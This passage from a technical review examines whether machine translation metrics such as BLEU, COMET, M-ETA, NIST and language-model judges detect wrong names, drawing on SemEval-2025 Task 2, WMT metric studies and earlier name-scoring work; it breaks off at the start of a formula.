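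Both test sets also have limited coverage of names and addresses. Neither has a category for postal addresses. DEMETR contains only translations into English, mostly of news and informational texts, with one reference each, and the whole-name replacements in ACES are all names of people. Because every pair contains an error, the results don't measure how often translation systems get names wrong.

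Later work has kept the method and addressed some of its limits. *ACES* (2023), a follow-up to the original test, tested the metrics submitted to WMT in 2023 on the same 36,476 examples. Some metrics that were also submitted in 2022 gave different scores for about 7% of the examples because the text was prepared differently. The follow-up scored only single sentences, although WMT had by then begun to evaluate English–German translations by the paragraph.

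*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses Span-ACES, a version of the test that marks where each planted error is, to evaluate language models that mark errors in translations. A sentence may also contain other errors, but the test labels only the planted one, so a model that correctly marks a second error loses points for a false alarm. The researchers therefore built a cleaner version with fewer unlabelled errors, including 1,155 examples of accuracy errors in 20 target languages. BLEU and TER cannot be tested this way because they score a segment without marking the errors in it.

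## Can two systems score alike and differ in the names they get right?

Two real translation systems can have nearly the same BLEU or COMET score even though one gets far more names right. This matters because developers usually have to choose between systems, while tests with planted errors show how a metric responds to one wrong name. The largest body of evidence comes from a 2025 competition on translating names.

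### How SemEval-2025 Task 2 scored names

SemEval is a yearly language-processing competition. In Task 2 of the 2025 round, 25 teams entered 53 systems that translated short English questions into up to ten languages, including Arabic, German, Japanese and Turkish. The organisers' overview, *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports that every question contains a name that is hard to translate. The organisers chose names whose English form, even when translated word for word, shares less than half its characters with the usual form in French, German, Italian and Spanish. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, give the example of the film *Night at the Museum*, whose Korean title means "The Museum Is Alive". Korean readers would be unsure which film a fluent literal translation referred to.

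More than half the names are titles of artworks, books, films, television series or music. Names of people make up about 11%, and addresses are not among the ten most common types.

The task measured entity accuracy with M-ETA (Manual Entity Translation Accuracy), which comes from *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Native speakers listed the acceptable forms of each name in their language. A program searches the translation for these forms and counts the name as correct if it finds at least one. The rest of the sentence has no effect on the result.

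```
M-ETA   = 100 × names with an acceptable form in the output / all names
Overall = 2 × COMET × M-ETA / (COMET + M-ETA)
```

The second line is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which the organisers used to rank the systems because it is low whenever either score is low. A system with a COMET score of 90 and no correct names would have an ordinary average of 45 but a harmonic mean of 0.

The German results in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Abubakar, Abdulkadir and colleagues, 2025) show that two systems can score alike and differ in the names they get right. The paper compares NLLB-200, a translation model that the team trained further on the task's data and on names from the online database Wikidata, with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the team only prompted.

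```
NLLB:    2 × 88.42 × 20.86 / (88.42 + 20.86) = 33.8
Gemini:  2 × 89.30 × 38.15 / (89.30 + 38.15) = 53.5
```

The COMET scores are less than one point apart, but the overall scores differ by almost 20 points. Ordinary averages would have been 54.6 and 63.7, a difference of only 9.1 points.

The harmonic mean also gives M-ETA, the score for names, much more influence on the ranking than COMET. For a system with a COMET score of 90 and an M-ETA of 40, one more point of M-ETA raises the overall score about five times as much as one more point of COMET. We have to compare the two scores separately to find out whether COMET alone would have identified the systems that were best at names.

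### Similar COMET scores, different names

Six of the systems that had to find the names in the questions themselves had COMET scores within 0.3 points of one another:

| Team | COMET | M-ETA |
|---|---|---|
| SALT | 91.8 | 77.1 |
| FII-UAIC-SAI | 91.6 | 68.2 |
| Lunar | 91.8 | 62.9 |
| YNU-HPCC | 91.8 | 62.0 |
| UAlberta | 91.9 | 46.7 |
| RAGthoven | 91.7 | 45.3 |

Of the six systems, the one with the highest COMET score got fewer than half the names right, while SALT's, which looked names up in Wikidata before translating, got more than three-quarters right. The gap also appears within single languages. For Turkish, SALT and RAGthoven have COMET scores of 93.74 and 93.73 but M-ETA scores of 77.9 and 50.1, according to provisional results on SapienzaNLP's *Entity-Aware Machine Translation Leaderboard*.

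Across the whole range of systems, COMET and M-ETA had a correlation of 0.80, so a system with a much higher COMET score was usually better at names too. But Conia and colleagues point out that a small difference in COMET can go with a very large difference in M-ETA.

RAGthoven's results give a rough idea of how much names affect COMET scores. The team also entered a version of its system that received the correct Wikidata entry for each name. With those entries, M-ETA rose from 45.3 to 88.5 and COMET rose from 91.7 to 95.0. If the names caused the whole increase in COMET, ten more correct names in every hundred would add about 0.8 points.

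Other changes can easily have an effect of that size. Abubakar and colleagues also tried a longer prompt for Gemini that included translated names and, for the languages with training data, ten sample translations. COMET rose in all ten languages, by 0.4 to 1.3 points, so a developer who relied on it would have adopted the longer prompt. But M-ETA fell in seven of the languages, though often only slightly. In French, COMET rose by 0.6 points while M-ETA fell from 38.8 to 35.3, which means nearly 190 fewer correct names in the test set.

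The comparison between Gemini with the short prompt and NLLB covers the six languages for which the team had training data:

| Language | COMET, NLLB | COMET, Gemini | M-ETA, NLLB | M-ETA, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 88.0 | 88.6 | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| French | 85.1 | 88.4 | 22.9 | 38.8 |
| German | 88.4 | 89.3 | 20.9 | 38.2 |
| Italian | 89.5 | 90.0 | 27.3 | 40.3 |
| Japanese | 88.9 | 91.1 | 12.7 | 35.1 |
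| Spanish | 91.3 | 91.7 | 32.8 | 47.9 |

Gemini's M-ETA score ranges from about 1.5 times NLLB's in Spanish and Italian to 2.8 times in Japanese, though Abubakar and colleagues describe it as almost twice NLLB's in nearly all languages. COMET also ranked Gemini higher in all six languages, but by less than one point in four of them. A developer would be unlikely to infer from so small a gap that one system gets 50% more names right than the other.

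These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the organisers picked the names for their difficulty, so the M-ETA scores don't measure how often current systems get ordinary names wrong.

### Equal BLEU scores and what human readers found

The competition did not use BLEU, but one of the teams did. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, scored 13 models on 5,082 pairs of English and Korean questions. Four of them are shown here, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

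| Model | BLEU | COMET | M-ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 38.7 | 92.0 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.1 | 90.9 | 48.3 |
| Grok 2 | 38.1 | 91.4 | 35.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.6 | 83.8 | 39.7 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 tied on BLEU, and Grok 2 scored slightly higher on COMET, yet Gemini got about 670 more names right. OpenAI's o1 had the best BLEU score of all 13 models but came fourth on names, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose BLEU score was half as high.

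Two readers fluent in both languages then checked 50 translations from each model, 650 in all. They found errors in 459 and wrong names in 266. The most common error, found in 308 translations, was that the model did something other than translate, such as answer the question. This may explain how a model could score low on BLEU and still get a fair number of names right.

The readers found the fewest errors in Grok 2's translations, although Gemini 1.5 Pro was much better at names. Fifty translations per model are too few to settle which model is better, but the two results can differ because M-ETA measures only whether names are right. On names, M-ETA agreed fairly well with the readers, marking the name as wrong in 88.7% of the translations where they had found a name error. This figure does not cover correct names that M-ETA marked as wrong. BLEU and COMET had a moderate correlation of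 0.41 with the readers' judgements of whether a translation was correct.

The paper that introduced M-ETA reports a similar tie. It also presents KG-MT, a system that retrieves names from Wikidata and adds them to the text before translating it. In Japanese, GPT-4 had a BLEU score of 48.7 and KG-MT 48.6, but their M-ETA scores were 22.9 and 42.2. In Turkish, GPT-4 had a higher BLEU score than KG-MT (44.8 to 41.2) even though it was worse at names, with an M-ETA score of 36.4 to KG-MT's 49.7.

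BLEU can also rise clearly when a system gets more names right. When Conia and colleagues added name retrieval to NLLB-200, its average M-ETA on these questions rose from 17.9 to 41.1 and its BLEU score from 39.5 to 51.8. The questions have fewer than 25 words, and a long title can make up much of one, so a correct name adds many matching n-grams. On ordinary WMT test sets, the same change raised BLEU by only 0.8 points, so a developer who tested only on those sets would have seen little sign of how much the system had improved at names.

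### An earlier case from 2020

Researchers noticed the same mismatch before language models became common in translation. Modrzejewski, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating External Annotation to improve Named Entity Translation in NMT*, trained systems to translate English news into German and Chinese. They used software to tag each English word in the name of a person, place or organisation. Some versions also had tags showing whether a word began or continued a name.

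They calculated BLEU on 1,997 sentences. For names, they took 300 of those sentences and checked whether each name in the reference appeared in the output in exactly the same form. Their percentages for German correspond to the following counts out of 641 names:

| German system | BLEU | Names matched |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | 32.60 | 451 (70.4%) |
| Tags for the type of name | 33.61 | 448 (69.9%) |
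| Tags for type and boundaries | 33.07 | 464 (72.4%) |

Tagging the type of name raised BLEU by one point, the largest gain of any version, but the tagged system matched three fewer names than the one without tags. That difference is too small to show that tagging made the system worse at names, but the gain in BLEU evidently did not come from names. The system that was best at names scored half a point lower in BLEU than the tagged system. A second name-recognition program ranked the three systems in the same order.

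Exact matching underestimates how many names each system gets right, because it rejects acceptable variants. A German speaker who checked the names by hand accepted 82.1% from the system without tags and 85.2% from the one with both kinds of tag. The speaker did not check the system with the best BLEU score.

In Chinese, the system with the highest BLEU score was also the best at names. In a human check, it got 68.1% of names right, compared with 63.2% for the system without tags. For organisations, the share rose from 57.4% to 64.3%, a relative increase of 12%, which Modrzejewski and colleagues report as their largest gain. But BLEU rose by only 0.16 points, from 26.29 to 26.45. Kocmi and colleagues found that a difference this small is no more reliable than a coin toss, so a developer would have had good reason to ignore it.

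### Does the problem grow as systems improve?

The problem of missed name errors may well grow as systems improve. When two systems both translate ordinary words well, a wrong name may be the main thing that makes one translation less useful than the other, but harmless differences in wording still change the BLEU score.

Babych and Hartley (2008), in *Sensitivity of automated MT evaluation metrics on higher quality MT output*, tested whether BLEU becomes less informative as translation quality rises. They used 100 texts, each translated by four systems and one human translator. Human judges had scored every translation for how much of the original meaning it kept. For each of the five translators, Babych and Hartley calculated the correlation between BLEU and the judges' scores across the 100 texts. They called this correlation BLEU's sensitivity, because it measures how well BLEU distinguishes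 a translator's better translations from the worse ones. They then compared the five sensitivities with the average quality of each translator's work.

BLEU tended to be less sensitive for better translators, with a correlation of −0.76 between sensitivity and quality. The researchers made the same calculation for a measure that counts the organisation names a name-recognition program finds in each translation. Their theory was that a poor translation destroys the context the program needs to recognise these names. For this measure, the correlation was only −0.22.

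Each of these correlations is based on only five points, so it would have to be stronger than about ±0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and −0.76 is not. One of the five points is a human translation, which is far better than the rest. *Tangled up in BLEU* warns that such outliers often lead to falsely confident conclusions about metrics.

The study also doesn't show that counting names is a better way to evaluate translations. The count included any organisation name the program recognised, even if it was the wrong one. Its sensitivity was steadier than BLEU's but low throughout, with a correlation of no more than about 0.25 with the judges' scores for any translator. BLEU also ranked the translators by overall quality better, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.87 for the name count.

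Babych and Hartley's explanation is that better systems make fewer mistakes with single words, so more of their remaining errors involve long-distance grammar or links between sentences, which BLEU measures poorly. A simpler explanation is that a good translator's texts vary less in quality, so any metric has smaller differences to detect. This would affect learned metrics too, and there is some evidence that it does. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) found that current metrics respond poorly to fine differences between translations of the same text, especially when the translations are all good and differ little in quality.

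*Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* tested the trend with many more systems. It measured each metric's accuracy on successive groups of 24 to 40 systems, from the earliest to the most recent. Every metric clearly became less accurate in at least seven language pairs, but in others its accuracy stayed level or rose. From English to German, metrics that compare surface wording became less accurate while learned metrics improved. None of this work measured the trend for names in particular.

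Error annotations by professional translators show how much names contributed to the errors of good systems in 2022. Song and Xu (2024), in *A Deep Analysis of the Impact of Multiword Expressions and Named Entities*, studied translations of 1,875 Chinese sentences into English by 14 systems from WMT. They marked idioms, other fixed expressions and names of more than one word in the Chinese text. They counted dates, percentages and sums of money as names.

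Names and fixed expressions made up 20.9% of the Chinese characters but accounted for 28.5% of the errors. Per character, errors were about one and a half times as frequent there as in the rest of the text. About 63% of these errors were major, compared with 47% elsewhere. The 28.5% figure may be somewhat too high, because Song and Xu counted every error that overlapped with a name or expression, even if the error extended well beyond it. The data also come from a single year and include no large language models, so they can't show whether the share rises as systems improve.

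Human raters gave the systems' translations significantly lower scores when the sentence contained the name of an organisation, a building or a creative work. Names of countries and cities had no significant effect.

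## Do learned metrics and AI judges catch these errors?

Learned metrics usually lower the score when a name is wrong, and they did so more reliably than BLEU and TER in tests with planted errors. But the drop is often too small to affect a comparison of two systems. Developers now also use large language models to judge translations. These models rank whole systems well but are less reliable on single segments, which is where errors in names occur.

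*Is this translation error critical?* (Sudoh, Takahashi and Nakamura, 2021) gives an example in which each output differs by one word or number from the reference, "The Pleiades cluster is situated 445 light-years from Earth".

| Change to the reference | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "far from Earth" instead of "from Earth" | 70.2 | 0.932 | 0.800 |
| 345 instead of 445 | 65.8 | 0.946 | 0.709 |
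| Mars instead of Earth | 78.3 | 0.909 | 0.640 |
| Hyades instead of Pleiades | 78.3 | 0.891 | 0.556 |
| "is not situated" instead of "is situated" | 70.2 | 0.892 | 0.028 |

The BLEU scores here are calculated from the formula. For the first output, Sudoh and colleagues print 42.3, which doesn't match the sentence they give. BLEU ranks both wrong names above the harmless change, while the learned metric BLEURT ranks the harmless change first. But BLEURT gives the unaltered reference 0.940, and the wrong planet lowers that score by 0.30 while the word "not" lowers it by 0.91, even though both errors make the output wrong about where the cluster is.

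### Letting COMET choose the translation

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for errors that COMET tolerates by using it to select translations. They trained a translation model for each direction between German and English, and drew 100 random translations of every test sentence. COMET then scored each of the 100 against all the others, as if the others were references, and the one with the highest average won:

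```
average(h) = [ COMET(source, h, h_1) + ... + COMET(source, h, h_100) ] / 100
```

If most of the 100 translations have the right name, one with a wrong name should not score highest unless the error hardly affects its score. Errors in the top-scoring translations therefore show which mistakes the metric barely penalizes. In one German sentence, a musician called Green leaves a band in 1970. The top translation under COMET had 1980, while the top one under chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words, had the right year. In another sentence, the top translation under COMET misspelled President Tebboune's name as "Tebboene".

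To see whether such cases were typical, Amrhein and Sennrich used about 1,000 sentences in each direction from the 2021 WMT test sets. Software found the names of people in each winning translation and compared them with those in the reference. The scores below combine the share of names in the reference that also appear in the translation with the share of names in the translation that also appear in the reference.

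| Translation | Into English | Into German |
|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Model's ordinary output | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| Winner under chrF++ | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| Winner under BLEU | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| Winner under COMET, 2020 version | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Winner under COMET, 2021 version | 58.2 | 53.3 |

Even the human translation scores well below 100, partly because the software makes mistakes. Both versions of COMET selected German translations with clearly worse names than BLEU did. The 2020 version did about as well as BLEU on translations into English. The 2021 version was worst in both directions, although its developers had trained it on more detailed ratings from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained annotators mark each error's type and severity.

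Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatched numbers by hand. About 4.4% of numbers were actually wrong in the translations selected with BLEU, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version.

The model's ordinary output, found by searching for the most probable translation, had more accurate names than the translations any of the metrics selected. Random samples contain more errors than users normally see, so the experiment exaggerates how often COMET would be given a wrong name to score. A second experiment directly measured how little COMET lowers the score for a wrong name, so that result does not depend on how common errors are in the samples.

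### A wrong name costs less than a misspelt noun

In the second experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich made one change to the human reference, scored it against the same 100 samples and recorded how far the average score fell. The table shows these drops for German-to-English translation, using the 2020 version of COMET. The three metrics have different scales, so the drops can be compared only within a column.

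| Change | COMET | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name replaced by another name | 0.122 | 2.28 | 4.85 |
| Number replaced by another number | 0.064 | 1.80 | 1.91 |
| Random noun replaced by another noun | 0.320 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| One letter of a name changed | 0.056 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| One letter of a random noun changed | 0.270 | 1.19 | 1.47 |

Changing one letter of a noun lowered the COMET score more than twice as much as replacing a name did, although most readers would understand the word despite the misspelling. Replacing a noun with another lowered the score nearly three times as much as replacing a name. That larger drop could be reasonable, because a random noun may turn the sentence into nonsense, while another name leaves it readable. Two good human translations of the same sentence differed in score by 0.111 on average, nearly as much as the score fell for a wrong name.

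BLEU and chrF++ scores drop more for names than for nouns, probably because, as in DEMETR, a name is more likely than an ordinary word to match the reference in the first place.

COMET's developers did not design it to compare a translation with random samples, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the experiment with two human references instead. They made the changes to the translation model's ordinary output. Every change lowered the score more than before, but replacing a name still lowered it less than replacing a noun (0.212 versus 0.496).

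### Retraining COMET

One possible explanation is that COMET's training data contain too few wrong names for it to learn how serious they are. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 artificial examples to the roughly 640,000 real ones. They took outputs containing a name or a number, changed a letter, a digit or a whole number, and subtracted a fixed penalty from the human rating.

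With the largest penalty they tried, the loss for a replaced name rose from 0.122 to 0.267, still less than the 0.320 for a replaced noun. The loss for adding one letter to a name was now 0.412, so the retrained metric penalised a misspelt surname more than a different person's surname. This may be because the artificial examples included misspelt names but no replaced ones. Adding more artificial data did not help.

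Retraining barely changed how well COMET's scores for whole systems agreed with human ratings. Across 18 language pairs, the average correlation moved by no more than 0.006. A metric can therefore become much more sensitive to names, or presumably much less, without visibly changing the correlation that developers usually check when choosing a metric.

Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the cause is XLM-R, the multilingual language model inside COMET, which may represent different numbers or rare names almost identically. The human ratings used to train metrics may also contribute. Sudoh and colleagues had three annotators classify 9,280 outputs from WMT and compared their labels with WMT's human ratings. The ratings were lowest for outputs that were incomprehensible or unrelated to the reference. They were higher for readable outputs that could seriously mislead, the class to which they assign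 "Mars" and "Hyades". A metric that learns to predict such ratings will also give too high a score to a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

Both COMET versions in these experiments are old. Newer metrics include COMET-22, xCOMET and the MetricX series, whose 2025 version is based on Google's language model Gemma 3. COMET-22 did much better than the 2020 version on the ACES tests that include names, so the losses in the table probably understate how much a newer metric would penalise a wrong name.

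Some developers tune their systems to score well on metrics, so selecting translations with a metric also happens outside the laboratory. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* measured how well metrics agree with people about which of two systems is better, on a scale from 0 to 1. COMET-22's agreement was 0.709 on all systems and 0.770 on a selection meant to account for such tuning. BLEU's was 0.77 on both. A system tuned to COMET can acquire whatever errors COMET tolerates, and these will not show in its COMET score.

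### Swapped names in the reference

Kim and colleagues' test, REBEAL, adds errors to the reference translation instead of the system's output. It scores the same output against a clean reference and against one with an added error. The score should normally fall when the reference gets worse. REBEAL covers translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean, and tests chrF and several neural metrics, but not BLEU or TER.

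For six of the seven kinds of fault, xCOMET and MetricX scored the output higher with the faulty reference in at most 14% of segments. For the seventh, swapped names, xCOMET did so in 27% of segments and MetricX in 23%. These figures rose to 38% and 30% when the fewest names were swapped. The figure for chrF was 98%, and its score rose by 43 points on average.

Swapping names cannot explain the chrF result. If the output has the right name, replacing that name in the reference removes matching characters, except for any letters the two names share, so the score should fall slightly, not rise by 43 points. An example from Kim and colleagues suggests that more than the names changed. The English source, "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours", contains no name. The clean German reference is "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden." The version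 with a "swapped" name is "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", which adds a surname and changes the wording throughout.

If many of the corrupted references have new wording that happens to be closer to the outputs, the scores would rise whatever the names were. The rise in chrF also shrinks from 49 points to 33 as more names are swapped, as one would expect if the rewording raised the score and the swapped names lowered it. The figures for xCOMET and MetricX come from the same references, so they don't measure how often either metric misses a swapped name. The same doubt applies to the finding that swapped names changed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

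### How common name errors are

Kim and colleagues also counted the errors that WMT's annotators had marked in real translations, and the faulty references do not affect these counts. Three sets of annotations have a separate category for names:

| Annotations | Names' share of system errors | Major errors among the references' name errors |
|---|---|---|
| English–Russian, 2022 | 4.0% | 19% |
| Hebrew–English, 2023 | 16.5% | 38% |
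| English–Spanish, 2024 | 1.4% | 100% (15 errors) |

The share is about twelve times as high for Hebrew–English as for English–Spanish. Written Hebrew normally omits most vowels, so a system has to supply them when it respells a name. English and Spanish share an alphabet, so many names need only copying. The three sets also differ in their texts and annotators, so the languages may not explain the whole gap.

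These shares help explain why a high correlation with human ratings is weak evidence that a metric catches errors in names. In the English–Spanish set, a metric that missed every name error could still have detected 98.6% of all errors.

The other sets of annotations include wrong names under mistranslation. Kim and colleagues tried to pick them out with simple rules, such as looking for a capitalised word inside the passage that the annotator had marked. For Hebrew–English, 65% of the passages this rule picked out were name errors. For English–Spanish, none were. They then estimated the number of name errors in each set's references from the rules' accuracy on the other two sets. The estimate for English–Russian was 19.6, close to the true number of 21, but the estimate for Hebrew–English was 0, when the true number was 55. Kim and colleagues therefore published no estimates for the remaining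 sets. A developer would have to test such a rule again for each new language pair.

### When the system is better than the reference

In the annotations, human references and systems are scored in penalty points per segment, with 5 for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, so lower is better. A human reference had the best score in five of the six sets from 2022 and 2023 that Kim and colleagues examined. In 2024, the best system beat the reference in all three language pairs.

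| Language pair, 2024 | Best system | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 1.69 | 1.96 and 2.23 (two references) |
| English–Spanish | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1.25 | 1.38 |

BLEU, TER and chrF measure how much a translation differs from a human reference, which is a sensible measure of quality only when the reference is the better translation. When a system makes fewer errors than the human translator, some of the differences that worsen its score are improvements.

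References are still useful. Between 52% and 81% of the 2024 reference segments had no marked error, and the table compares averages over all kinds of error, so it does not show that systems had become better than translators at names. But a developer can no longer tell from a low score for a name whether the system or the reference is wrong, so someone has to check the source.

### Quality estimation and critical errors

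Quality estimation avoids the problem because it doesn't use a reference. For a house number or a postcode, the source text is enough to find the error. Early metrics of this kind used the source poorly, as COMET-QE's results on wrong numbers in DEMETR showed, but the later COMET-Kiwi did fairly well on the ACES tests that include names.

WMT has also run tasks in which a program doesn't grade the translation but only decides whether it contains a critical error, and wrong names are one kind of critical error. This is closer to what an office sending letters needs to know. In the data that the organisers supplied for developing programs in 2022, about 5.5% of the translations had a critical error. Their own baseline program flagged the same number of translations as there were critical errors, so its results are easy to convert into cases. Out of 1,000 English–German translations, 55 would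 have a critical error:

| Setting | Critical errors found | Critical errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained (limited training data) | 9 | 46 | 46 |
| Unconstrained | 50 | 5 | 5 |

The English–Portuguese results were similar, with 12% of critical errors found in the constrained setting and 90% in the unconstrained one. The gap suggests that a program can learn to find critical errors from suitable examples, and that general training in translation quality doesn't provide them. These results cover all critical errors, so the figure for names could be higher or lower than 90%. WMT also warned that the texts and annotations differed from the previous year's, which is a reason not to expect 90% on a developer's own letters.

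### Language models as judges

A developer can also give a general-purpose language model the source and the output and ask it for a score. In 2025, WMT compared such judges with older metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* reports how well they agree with human ratings on which of two systems is better overall, and on which of two translations of the same segment is better, with ties allowed. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, here with access to the reference translation.

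| Judge or metric | Agreement on systems | Agreement on segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |

The language models were the best at comparing systems, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did worse than BLEU on single segments. A judge can make many mistakes on single segments and still rank systems correctly because the mistakes partly cancel out over a whole test set, but this doesn't help the person whose address is wrong. TASER's agreement on segments fell from 0.549 to 0.499 without a reference, so references still helped a strong model.

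The organisers were surprised that BLEU did well against COMET-22 and MetricX-25, since learned metrics had done better in earlier years. They had chosen unusually difficult texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages, and they say the result needs more analysis. The result concerns overall quality, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that BLEU is poor at ranking translations with wrong names.

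In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models the narrower question of which of two Chinese translations was more faithful to the source, meaning that it omitted, distorted and invented less. A wrong name makes a translation less faithful, but so do many other errors. Three people judged the same pairs, about 1,600 translated from English and 1,600 from Russian. Among pairs where the people preferred one translation, DeepSeek-R1, the judge used for the main results, agreed with them on 64.8% of those from English and 72.5% of those from Russian.

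The verdicts also depended on things unrelated to quality. Gao and colleagues showed seven models pairs of translations from English, each in both orders, and on average about a third of the verdicts on faithfulness changed with the order. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 favoured translations by earlier models of their own series more than human judges did. A developer who has a model's successor check its translations may therefore get too favourable a verdict.

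Scoring faithfulness separately can still reveal problems that an overall score hides. COMET-Kiwi ranked the translation model ALMA-13B-R at or near the top of the six systems that Gao and colleagues compared, but DeepSeek-R1's verdicts put it second to last for faithfulness. ALMA's translations were fluent, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it tends to invent content. Because the faithfulness ranking comes from a language model rather than people, it is a reason to read ALMA's output more closely, but not yet proof of a fault.

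All of these judges are older models, and the much stronger ones released since may well make fewer mistakes. But without a reference, even a strong judge needs more than the source text to catch some errors in names. It can detect that "14" has become "41" by comparing the output with the source, but it can detect that a literal Korean translation of *Night at the Museum* is wrong only if it has learned the film's usual Korean title. If neither the judge nor the translation system has learned that title, the judge will accept the error.

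## Can names be scored separately?

Developers who can't rely on a general metric to detect wrong names can score names separately. *Name Translation as a Machine Translation Evaluation Task* (Hirschman, Reeder and colleagues) proposed this in 2000, two years before BLEU. A separate score reveals differences that BLEU misses. But most such scores only test whether the expected name appears somewhere in the output, and a translation can contain the right name and still be wrong.

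### The first name scores

Hirschman and colleagues were concerned with errors that would make a search fail. A system might translate "Helmut Kohl" in a German article as "Helmut Cabbage", because *Kohl* also means cabbage. One system translated the Spanish for Harvard Law School as "Harvard School of the Right". They argued that names are better suited to automatic scoring than whole sentences, because a name usually has one correct translation or a few variants of it.

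Hirschman and colleagues marked the names in the English version of an article that also existed in Spanish, and a program looked for the closest match to each name in the output of two systems. A partial match counted as half an error. For the first system, 22 of the 40 names matched fully, 8 partly and 10 not at all, for an error rate of (10 + 8/2)/40, or 35%. But about half of the "missing" names had a good translation in another form, such as an acronym, so they put the true error rate at around 25%.

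In *The Naming of Things and the Confusion of Tongues* (2001), Reeder, Miller and colleagues repeated the test on 100 Spanish newspaper articles, each with two expert translations into English. They took 2,646 names from one translation and searched for them in the other. Fewer than 80% matched exactly. When the program ignored capitalization and accents and treated "10" and "ten" as equal, 86.1% matched. Almost half of the remaining mismatches were partial matches, for example because the translators ordered the words of a name differently.

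They then compared the name scores with earlier human ratings of adequacy, which measure how much of the meaning a translation keeps:

| Translator | Names matched (%) | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Second human translator | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| PAHO | 74.5 | 82.9 |
| Globalink | 65.5 | 77.0 |
| Pangloss | 63.2 | 52.6 |
| Systran | 61.5 | 77.1 |

Reeder and colleagues had hoped that the name score would predict adequacy, but it did so only roughly. Pangloss matched slightly more names than Systran, although its translations were far worse. The relaxed rules may explain part of this, since they no longer penalised missing capital letters, which Pangloss often lost. For an office that sends letters, however, the weak correlation is a reason to keep the name score, because a score that closely followed adequacy would add little to an adequacy score.

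In 2002, Papineni and colleagues reported a separate score for names, the Named Entity translation Evaluator (NEE), alongside BLEU. Two annotators tag the names in the reference, which is the only step that needs people. A program then lists the different names in each article or paragraph, removes accents, capitals and possessive endings, writes numbers in one form, and searches the output for an exact match to each name. Because capitals are removed, the colour green matches a musician called Green.

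Human translators matched one another on only about 60% of names from Arabic, so an Arabic–English system with an NEE score of 60 might have every name right or 40% of them wrong. Reeder and colleagues divided each system's score by the human translators' score, which raises PAHO's from 74.5 to 86.6. This corrects the average but doesn't show which unmatched names are errors. M-ETA's lists of acceptable forms can identify them, but native speakers have to compile a list for every name.

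### Giving names more weight

Another approach keeps a single score for the whole text but makes names count for more. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, introduced the NIST metric, a variant of BLEU from the US standards institute of that name. It weights each matching n-gram by its rarity in the reference translations:

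```
weight of a word   = log2( all words / occurrences of the word )
weight of w_1..w_n = log2( occurrences of w_1..w_(n-1)
                           / occurrences of w_1..w_n )
```

In a reference set of 22,000 words, a name that occurs once has a weight of log2(22,000), or 14.4 bits. If "the" makes up one word in sixteen, its weight is 4 bits, so a missing name counts 3.6 times as much as a missing "the".

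The advantage over other words is much smaller. The metric gives rarer words more weight, and names are rare only on average. If "before" occurs 20 times, its weight is 10.1 bits, and any ordinary word that occurs only once has the same 14.4 bits as the name. If most of the letters in the test set go to Graz and the city's name occurs 100 times, its weight drops to 7.8 bits, less than that of "before".

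Longer runs that include a rare name can add nothing to the score. If "Graz" occurs once in the reference translations, the pair made up of "Graz" and the next word also occurs once, so the pair's weight is log2(1/1), which is zero. Doddington found that the weighting improved agreement with human adequacy ratings for single words but worsened it for runs of three or more. He suspected that the reference translations contained too little text to estimate how rare the longer runs are.

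A more recent experiment shows how little names affect NIST scores. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Entity Translation Problem via Translation Difficulty and Context Diversity*, retrained a Chinese–English system with extra examples of difficult names. They also tested TermMind, which inserts a name's translation into the source sentence.

| System | Names matched (%) | BLEU | NIST |
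|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.6 | 27.93 | 9.62 |
| Retrained with extra examples | 90.2 | 27.95 | 9.63 |
| TermMind | 87.5 | 27.25 | 9.60 |

The retrained system matched far more names, but its NIST score rose by only 0.01. TermMind also did better than the original on names but scored lower on both metrics. When two human annotators each compared the original and retrained systems on 200 sentences, however, they preferred the retrained one in 201 of their 400 judgements and the original in 113.

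Li, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *Name-aware Machine Translation*, gave extra weight to names themselves instead of to rare words. Their variant of BLEU needs a reference in which people have marked the names:

```
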